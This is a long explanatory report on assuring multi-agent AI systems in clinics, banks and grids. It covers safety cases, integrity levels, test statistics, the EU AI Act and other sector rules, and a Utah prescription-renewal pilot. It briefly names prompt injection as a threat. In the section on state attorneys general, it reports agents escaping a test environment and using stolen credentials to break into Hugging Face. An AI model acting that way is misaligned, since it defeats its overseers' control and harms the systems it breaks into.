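# Safety and trust requirements for multi-agent systems in health care, finance and energy

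## What assurance means for systems of agents

In engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, and also the work of producing that confidence. Aircraft makers, railway signalling engineers and chemical plant operators have practised it for decades. It now matters for software agents too, because clinics, trading firms and grid operators have begun to let agents act or advise where a mistake can hurt someone.

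An agent is software that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out towards a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. In health care, one agent might read a patient's request to renew a prescription while another checks the request against the patient's other medicines. In finance, rival firms' trading programs react to price changes caused by one another's orders, so they form a multi-agent system even though nobody designed it. In an electricity network, controllers on neighbouring solar installations adjust their output to hold the local voltage steady, and each adjustment changes the voltage at the other installations.

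How much anyone can verify about an agent depends on how its behaviour is produced. A fixed program follows written rules that a reviewer can read, and the same inputs in the same state produce the same output. A learned controller computes its actions with a formula, usually a neural network, whose numbers are set by training, for instance in a simulator. The formula may stay fixed after training and give repeatable results, but nobody wrote the rule it follows, and a reviewer cannot find that rule by reading the numbers. A language-model agent uses a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text, to choose its next step, and connects that model to tools such as a database or a payment interface. Its instructions (the prompt) and much of what it reads are ordinary sentences, so nobody can list all its possible inputs. Its output usually also involves a random draw. Raza,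 Sapkota and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of risk management for such systems, that this randomness makes behaviour hard to repeat and therefore hard to trace, verify and audit.

Most such agents work in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as observing, reasoning, acting and updating a memory, repeatedly, until a stopping condition is met. Errors can accumulate from one round to the next, and some actions are irreversible. With several agents, the loops are linked because what one agent does becomes part of what another observes.

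### What there is to be confident about

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage property, as with the voltage controllers. It is information-critical if its failure corrupts, leaks or withholds information that people's health, money or rights depend on, as with a payment system. A prescription system is both, because a wrong entry in a medication record can lead to a patient being poisoned.

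Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves reliance, and trust is the reliance that people or other agents place in it. People can trust a system more than the evidence supports, as when a physician approves every recommendation unread, or less, as when an operator has learned to ignore a reliable alarm. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from Britain's national programme on responsible AI, stresses that trust also varies with the setting. People may reasonably rely on a system in one domain and not in another, and general-purpose models end up being used well outside the conditions that anyone assessed. Assurance is concerned with trustworthiness, because raising trust in an unreliable system, for example by making it more persuasive, would do harm.

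Al-Refai and colleagues divide trustworthiness into five dimensions because it is too broad to test as a whole. Their survey covers power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks. It leaves out hospitals and banks, but the five dimensions apply fairly easily to the prescription example.

Safety and constraint satisfaction is the extent to which actions stay within physical, operational, legal and procedural limits. For example, the prescription system renews only the prescriptions it is permitted to renew. Robustness and reliability concern behaviour in bad conditions as well as good ones, such as when the pharmacy database times out, a record is missing or a patient describes a symptom in slang. They depend heavily on the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the designers built the system, and on whether the system detects that it has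 left that domain and falls back to something safe. Transparency and interpretability concern whether people can inspect what the agents did and why. An explanation that an agent composes afterwards may only rationalise the outcome, so explanations should be testable. Accountability and auditability mean that investigators can later reconstruct a decision and say who was responsible for it. This requires logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, a record of which version was running, and a documented way for a human to override the system. Privacy and security cover the protection of data, models and tools against leaks and manipulation. A threat specific to language-model agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

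These dimensions can conflict. For example, a log complete enough to reconstruct every decision is also a second copy of the patient's history that someone could steal.

Al-Refai and colleagues rated nine classes of agent design on all five dimensions. They rated multi-agent systems medium on robustness and transparency, and low on safety, accountability, and privacy with security. The ratings are qualitative judgements from the literature, so they have little value as measurements. The low safety rating is well reasoned, though, because safety becomes a property of the whole system, and agents that each look reasonable alone can produce an unsafe result together.

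### Claims, arguments and evidence

A system can be assured only against particular requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that verification cannot start until the right behaviour has been specified. Requirements can come from the law, a technical standard or the system's owner.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Bishop and Bloomfield's *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* sets out a general structure for such arguments, combining methods for hazardous plant with methods for design faults in software. Later guidance has extended the idea to driverless vehicles and machine-learned components.

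Suppose a clinic wants to claim that its renewal system never renews a drug outside an approved list. The system contains a language-model agent, which reads the requests, and a small fixed program, the gate, which every renewal has to pass. The argument breaks the claim into parts that people can check separately:

- The gate rejects every drug code that is not on its list. Here the evidence can be complete. The drug database holds a finite number of codes, and a tester can feed all of them to the gate.
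- No renewal reaches the pharmacy except through the gate. The evidence might be the access settings, which give the pharmacy's credential to the gate alone, and a report from outsiders who tried to get round it.
- The list in the gate is the list that the physicians approved. A signed and dated record will do.

The language model appears nowhere in this argument. It could misread every request it received and the claim would still stand.

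It is much harder to support the claim that the system never renews a listed drug for a patient whom the drug would now harm, because that depends on the agent's judgement. No tester can try every possible patient, so the evidence has to come from a sample of cases for which physicians have marked the right answer, and "never" has to become "rarely". Writing out the assurance case exposes such weaknesses but does not fix them. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) complained that people who need to justify very strict requirements tend to combine different sorts of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. Presenting the same reasoning as a diagram would not solve that problem.

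### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers have a standard way of stating how rare failures must be. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers protective functions that depend on electronics and software, such as a relay that disconnects an overheating transformer. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand separates requirements for what such a function must do from requirements for how likely it must be to do it. Safety integrity levels (SILs) grade that likelihood.

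The measure depends on how often the function has to act. The British safety regulator, HSE, sets the threshold at once a year. Up to that frequency, a function is in low-demand mode, and the measure is the probability that it fails when called on. Above it, or in continuous operation, the measure is the failure rate per hour.

| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
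|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on the risk. If a transformer would overheat dangerously once a year without protection, and its owner can tolerate one such event in 2,000 years, the relay may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. That is a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3. The level applies to the whole protective function, including sensors and switches, so a language model cannot have a SIL of its own.

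A SIL is also a target, which a system may not reach. The standard recommends stricter development practices for higher levels. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what those practices show about the dependability a system has achieved.

The rules for AI are changing. Edition 2 of IEC 61508 is in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3. The draft sorts AI software into technology classes, roughly by how far established safety methods work for it. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British posting of the draft's first part, the new edition will apply to class I software, and to class II only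 with extra requirements from a companion specification. For class III, it offers a safety integrity level for the hardware that runs the software, but no route for the software itself.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI-controlled equipment that a conventional safety function guards. The clinic's gate is a conventional guard. IEC 61508 would do little else for the clinic, because the standard mainly covers harm to people and the environment from failing equipment, and its table has no row for a leaked medical record or a misdirected payment.

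### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers run a system on n independent cases, drawn from the same mix that it will meet in use, and it never fails. If its true probability of failure per case is p, a clean run of that length has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out every p for which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p left standing solves

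(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 3,000 it is 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million takes 3 million trials. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the tests have not shown that it is. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

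The conditions for this result are easy to break. A hundred test patients who are variations on ten real ones are not a hundred independent trials. Test cases from one hospital may not match the mix at another. Someone also has to recognise each failure as a failure. Finally, an attacker does not choose cases at random. A system with a failure rate of one in a million fails every time for an attacker who has found an input that triggers the failure, so 3/n does not measure security.

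The low-demand targets in the table look manageable. About 30 demands without a failure bring the bound down to the ceiling of SIL 1, and about 30,000 bring it down to the ceiling of SIL 4. The continuous targets are much harder to demonstrate. After t hours without a failure, the bound is 3/t failures per hour, so SIL 1 takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years, and SIL 4 takes 34,000 years.

Two papers made this argument famous in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a typical requirement for flight controls, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait on average 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. Testing remains impractical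 even if faults are repaired as they are found. Butler and Finelli took one program from an earlier experiment and extrapolated the fall in its failure rate as bugs were removed. They projected that it would meet the target after 23 removals, and that finding the twenty-third bug would take around 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and derived a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that it survives a further t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To expect an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Someone with good prior grounds for confidence may conclude more, but most of that confidence was there before the test.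 In their example, a person who tests for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the program has a median life of a million must essentially believe in that figure before testing.

One exception matters for agents. Butler and Finelli allowed that even extreme levels of reliability might be measurable in a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for their 10⁻⁹ target drops to 1.32 years. A prescription system looks somewhat like this, since a computer can run recorded or invented cases through it overnight. But judging the answers does not speed up in the same way. If a physician needs five minutes per case, 3 million cases take 250,000 physician hours. Littlewood and Strigini noted a similar shift in 2011. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible,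 and the doubt was now about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct.

They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from the 1993 paper, which contained none. What testing can support depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. A clinic willing to run enough tests can readily support a claim of one failure in a thousand cases, but testing alone cannot show that a continuously operating system meets a very strict target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Formal proof can go further than testing for properties that have been specified exactly, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which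 may not match the real ones.

### From one agent to ten

Suppose a task passes through ten steps, each handled by a different agent, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so roughly one task in ten fails. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 trials per step without a failure, compared with 300 to show 99%.

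The independence assumption matters less here than one might expect. The chain would succeed 90% of the time if the failures never coincided and 99% of the time if they always did. Every other pattern gives a rate between these two, and independence gives one close to the lower figure.

Having a second agent check the first helps most when their errors are independent. If each agent errs on 1% of cases, independently, both err on the same case one time in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain why that figure is too optimistic, even for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, and a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each agent errs on a tenth of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each agent's error rate is still 1%, but both err together on 1% of the hard cases, which is one case in 1,000 overall,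 ten times the rate that independence predicts. This happens even if the agents share nothing but the difficulty of their work. Agents that run on the same language model share much more, so their rate of joint errors is probably higher still.

If testers measured the 99% on each agent alone, they probably used clean inputs, but in the chain the fourth agent works on whatever the third one produced. Al-Refai and colleagues describe how small errors spread along such connections, and how agents that coordinate in ordinary language can report conditions that do not exist. An agent's success rate in the chain may therefore be well below its rate when tested alone. It can also be higher, if later agents correct earlier errors. Finding out requires a test of the whole system, which is sometimes impossible. A trading firm can test its own programs together, but it cannot include its competitors'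 programs. Even within one product, as RAi UK observe, the components often come from several organisations, which makes it less clear who is responsible for the result.

### When the model, the prompt or a tool changes

Test results apply only to the version tested, in the environment where it ran. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to carry a reliability figure over from one environment to another. There is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix.

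Changing the model in a language-model agent replaces the part that makes the decisions. Editing even a few words of the prompt can alter behaviour on cases the editor never considered. A new version of a tool changes what the agent observes or can do; for example, a drug database might start returning doses in micrograms instead of milligrams. After any of these changes, strictly speaking, the count of successes goes back to zero. The old results are still some evidence, as experience with a similar product would be, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also calculated that, for an observer who starts from ignorance, the expected chance of success on the next attempt after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a supplier's last ten updates all met the target, the expected chance that the next one will is 11/12,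 or about 92%.

The supplier of a hosted model can replace it at a time the system's owner did not choose. Chance and colleagues observe that most standards assume that requirements stay fixed and that development moves from requirements to design, testing and then deployment. That sequence fits badly where a system adapts during use, and they argue for assurance that continues at run time.

An assurance case records which evidence depends on which part of the system. When the clinic installs a new language model, the exhaustive test of the gate remains valid because it didn't involve the model. A new set of drug codes would invalidate that test. The clinic can reuse the questions and answers in the physicians' sample of marked cases, but it has to run the whole sample again with the new model. Designs in which a component outside the model grants permission to act therefore lose less evidence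 with each model update. Al-Refai and colleagues also rate these designs highest, with top marks on every dimension except transparency, although the designs require more complicated engineering and give the agent less freedom.

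## What the law requires in each sector

Legislation sets many of the requirements for the clinic, the trading firm and the grid operator. The broadest law is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which applies the same duties to a dose calculator, a credit score and a grid controller. Those duties do not apply yet, so the binding rules still come from each sector's own laws, most of which legislators wrote without considering agents.

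### Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

Under the Act, these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an EU product safety law covers and an outside body must assess before sale. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III.

The law usually treats medical software as a product. Under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a government, has to assess software in these classes. The clinic's renewal system would probably count as a medical device, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software which checks a patient's own data for drug interactions and excessive doses is one.

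In finance, Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and the systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not list company loans, payments or securities trading, so an agent that can withdraw all the money from a current account is not high-risk, even though a formula that scores applicants for a €500 loan is.

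For energy, Annex III lists safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined "safety component". The term now means a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

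A learned voltage controller is a safety component if its failure could push the voltage high enough to start a fire in someone's home. This holds even if the supplier describes the controller as a way to cut energy losses, which is performance optimisation. The supplier needs a hazard analysis to find out whether such a failure is possible. The analysis should cover the controllers as a group, since fifty faulty inverters may be dangerous even if a single one is harmless.

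The Act exempts a system whose use is on the list if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile individuals. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The Act calls a company a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in a marked-up text of the Act, providers outside the EU are covered too if they sell into it. Most of the work falls on the provider:

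| Article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance |
| 10 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
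| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to manipulated data and inputs |

Much of this can be used in an assurance case. However, Article 9 of the Act requires a probabilistic threshold without setting its value, so the provider chooses one that suits the purpose. Providers have a reason to choose a looser threshold, because it takes fewer trials without a failure to support. Technical standards were supposed to narrow that choice, but they are late.

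Outside scrutiny also varies by sector. A notified body examines the medical device, but the providers of credit scores and grid components assess their own products. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

Deployers have duties as well. They have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they have to make sure they are relevant and representative. A bank also has to assess the effect on individuals' fundamental rights before it starts scoring them.

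### When the duties apply

The July 2026 amendments moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it made these changes because standards and guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses subject to the December 2027 date.

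If the first unit of a model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model with no new duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier therefore has a reason to launch a scoring agent in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged. Replacing the language model inside an agent would seem to be a significant change. Editing the prompt is harder to classify, although it can alter the agent's behaviour just as much.

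The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and left it to machinery law, but they kept medical devices in. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to identify duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection. As a result, medical suppliers do not yet know exactly how much of Articles 9 to 15 they will have to meet separately.

### Medical device law and the FDA

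Device manufacturers in the EU already have to manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. The 2017 ruling on drug-checking software also held that when a product is made of several modules, device law covers only those with a medical purpose and leaves out the rest, such as billing. A manufacturer of a multi-agent product can therefore define the device to include only some of the product's agents, but it must then show that the other agents cannot corrupt what happens inside the device.

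Since 2016, American law has exempted software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must give recommendations to a health care professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions. It said that it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

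An agent that renews a prescription by itself does not fit the exemption, which covers only software that makes recommendations. A state can waive its own licensing law for such an agent, as Utah has done, but it cannot waive federal device law.

A manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, listing the modifications it intends to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits yearly retraining on new scans, but it is much less useful to a clinic whose supplier replaces a hosted language model unannounced, since nobody could have described that change in advance.

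### Operational resilience in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies since 17 January 2025. It covers failures of information technology and attacks on it, whether or not the system uses AI, and makes a firm's board ultimately responsible for managing these risks.

A firm has to test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year, and supervisors can require larger firms to undergo simulated attacks every three years. The firm has to notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. It remains responsible for services it buys from outside. It has to keep a register of its technology suppliers, and its contracts for critical functions have to include rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for ending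 the arrangement.

For a firm that uses agents from several suppliers, these contract terms may matter more than anything in the AI Act, because they already apply and cover payments and trading as well as credit. But DORA protects only the operation of a system and the security of its data, so a credit-scoring agent that is always available could comply fully even if it underrates every self-employed applicant.

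### Grid reliability and cybersecurity

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above. The standards become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. One standard requires grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate. A language model can advise such an operator, but the company still needs the certified person.

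NERC's cybersecurity standards cover a device if its loss or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. They would clearly cover an agent that can open a circuit breaker, but would not cover one that drafts next month's maintenance plan. For the most important systems, the company has to record which software is installed, authorise every change and try it in a test environment first. These rules are sensible for model updates too, if the company controls when the updates happen.

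The 100-kilovolt threshold excludes most local networks, which contain the solar installations and their voltage controllers. State regulators and technical standards for connecting equipment govern these networks. In Europe, a 2024 network code covers the cybersecurity of companies that are important to cross-border electricity flows. All these rules apply to equipment whether or not it contains AI, and none sets an acceptable error rate for a learned controller.

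### How US bank regulators treat agents

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them, and have independent experts challenge them. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is looser and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The definition of a model now covers only complex quantitative methods. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

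A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", the only official reason given. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, interprets this as an admission that no fixed framework could keep up. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is more critical and objects that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

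Despite the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools that the guidance leaves out, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. Excluding agents is odd because the guidance already addresses the difficulties that a team of them presents. It asks banks to consider the combined risk from models that interact, share data or depend on the same assumptions, and to validate models from vendors who withhold their code.

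State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, went further in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI. On 24 September, 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. According to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026), their letter cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. The attorneys general want federal oversight of safety testing, government investigations of incidents with public findings, and no federal override of state laws.

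Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the attorneys general's letter with the approach of federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The contrast is fair, but the letter is mainly about the companies that develop AI. Even if Congress granted every request in the letter, a bank would still need to know how to validate an agent it had bought.

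The OCC (2026) then filled part of the gap in the autumn with a framework for its examiners, aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence". It suggests grading an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, vendors, audit and recovery, but its controls are illustrative, and banks need not treat this technology as a separate category of risk.

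Bank supervisors are also asking more questions about AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that AI had become a topic in routine examinations. In October, Reuters's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether agents took part in their cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing for better recovery plans. The October report relies on six unnamed sources.

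Examiners' questions matter less if a bank faces no consequences for a bad answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally.

### A credit decision by three suppliers' agents

Suppose a bank in the EU uses three agents to lend to individuals. The data agent, a language model from supplier A, reads an applicant's bank statements and fills in a form with income, debts and missed payments. The scoring agent, a trained formula from supplier B, uses the form to estimate the applicant's probability of default, and the bank rejects anyone above 8%. The letter agent, a language model from supplier C, writes to rejected applicants.

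An applicant earns €3,200 a month from two employers, but the data agent finds only one of them and enters €1,900. The scoring agent then returns a score of 11% instead of the 6% that the correct income would have given, and the letter agent writes that the applicant's income is too low. The decision is wrong, even though the scoring formula and the letter are both correct for the income that the data agent entered.

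Suppose the data agent gets the income wrong for 2% of applicants, and one in ten of those errors reverses the decision. Out of 100,000 applicants, 200 would get the wrong decision. A's tests would reveal 2,000 errors, but not which ones reversed a decision. B's tests would reveal none of them if B validated the formula on verified incomes. Someone has to test the three agents together to find the wrong decisions.

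Whether the law requires that depends on what counts as the system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, but it doesn't define where one system stops and the next begins. The scoring agent is plainly high-risk. A could argue that its agent only prepares data, and C that its agent only words a decision already made. But the Act also refers to suppliers of AI systems that are "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, so one system can contain others. I think the three agents should be read as parts of one system if they have a single purpose, which here is deciding on loans. No court has had to rule on this, since the duties do not apply yet.

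The roles then depend on who assembled the chain. If B sells the whole chain under its own name, B is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank buys three products and connects them for its own use, it is probably both the provider and the deployer of the combined system. The bank might instead argue that it only deploys B's product and that A's agent is a source of input data. If that argument succeeded, the bank would avoid most of Articles 9 to 15 but would still have to ensure that the input data are relevant and representative.

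If the bank is the provider, the evidence is spread out like this:

| Evidence | Who can produce it | Who needs to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the data agent on real statements | A, or the bank on its own applicants | The bank |
| Accuracy and bias of the score | B | B for its own product, and the bank |
| Rate of wrong decisions by the whole chain | The bank | The bank, in its technical documentation |
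| Agreement between the letter's reasons and the score | The bank, with data from B and C | The bank |
| Log of each application, with the version of each agent | All three suppliers and the bank | The bank |

The bank needs its suppliers' help to fill in this table. The Act requires a written agreement in which each supplier specifies the information, technical access and help that the provider needs, with an exception for most free and open-source components. Also, if someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with the new one and share the necessary information and technical access. The 2026 amendments specified that this includes documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and made a breach of either duty punishable by a fine.

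That second duty lapses if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Supplier A could put this in its terms, and a bank that used the data agent anyway would have to gather the evidence itself. DORA gives the bank some leverage, because a supplier that supports a critical function has to accept inspection as a condition of the contract.

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. Supplier B may therefore also have to explain the score to the applicant, even though A caused the error.

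In the United States, the rules would divide the same chain differently. The model risk guidance covers the scoring agent if it is a conventional statistical model, but not the two language models. Lenders still have to explain refusals, however. In testimony to Congress, Lee (2025) cites 2023 guidance from the federal consumer finance regulator that the reasons must be specific and accurate. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it does not depend on that guidance or on the kind of software. The reason "Your income is too low" is specific but inaccurate, and the lender cannot discover the error by examining the scoring agent.

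### General rules or rules for agents

Supporters of general rules want to regulate systems by what they can do to people, whatever technology they use. For example, a law about language-model agents would not cover the OCC's rules-based agent, which can still send money to the wrong account. Definitions also become outdated quickly, and firms design around them. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. Banks also have a commercial interest in this position. In March, two of their trade groups asked for voluntary guidance on agents (*ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In August, one of them called for a single risk-based federal framework that would override state laws (*ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial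 services*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

The opposing argument is that general rules rest on assumptions that do not hold for agents. Model validation works best on a system that gives the same answer to the same question and leaves a person to act on it. Even the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group, accepts in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that agents do neither, and that less certainty at the start calls for more vigilance afterwards. The National Consumer Law Center and other advocates ask Congress to watch closely how consumer protection law applies to agents (NCLC 2026).

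Agents also raise questions that did not arise under older rules, such as how a bank can tell whether an agent really acts for its customer. Senator Mark Warner's AI Agent Act would have the US standards institute, NIST, identify open protocols and develop model technical standards for agents that act on a user's behalf. The American Fintech Council (2026), a trade group, supports that part of the bill. A financial regulator in Dubai has published a paper on the same problem of delegated authority. Securities regulators have long had separate requirements for trading algorithms, which provide a precedent for rules of this kind.

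The two approaches conflict less than lobbyists suggest. General law handles responsibility well, since responsibility for a wrongly refused loan should not depend on whether an agent, a spreadsheet or a clerk was used to refuse it. But rules on identity, permissions, logging between agents and the ability to stop them need technical detail that a general law cannot give. Little of that detail exists so far. In the AI Act, for example, the 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that notified bodies use to declare their expertise.

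For the three-supplier chain, a short testing rule would help more than a definition of agents. Anyone who connects several systems to make a decision about a person would have to test them together. The AI Act arguably implies this already, but a bank can currently avoid the requirement by calling its three purchases separate systems. The rule would not cover agents that belong to rival firms and interact only in a market, because nobody connected them.

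## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah became the first American state to let AI renew prescriptions when it waived part of its licensing law for Doctronic, a New York start-up. State officials and the company signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). Renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

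In its proposal, which forms part of the contract, Doctronic calls the product "a multi-agent AI system" but does not explain what the separate agents do. On its website, the company lists more than 100 specialised agents for its whole platform (*Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to judge the system as a whole, by comparing its decisions with those of physicians. Physicians review every decision at first and fewer later on, and the system is supposed to escalate doubtful cases to a physician, who then decides.

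The waiver lets the system renew only drugs on a list of about 190, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The state's licensing division agrees not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice, but federal law, including the FDA's device rules, still applies. Either the state or the company can end the arrangement at any time.

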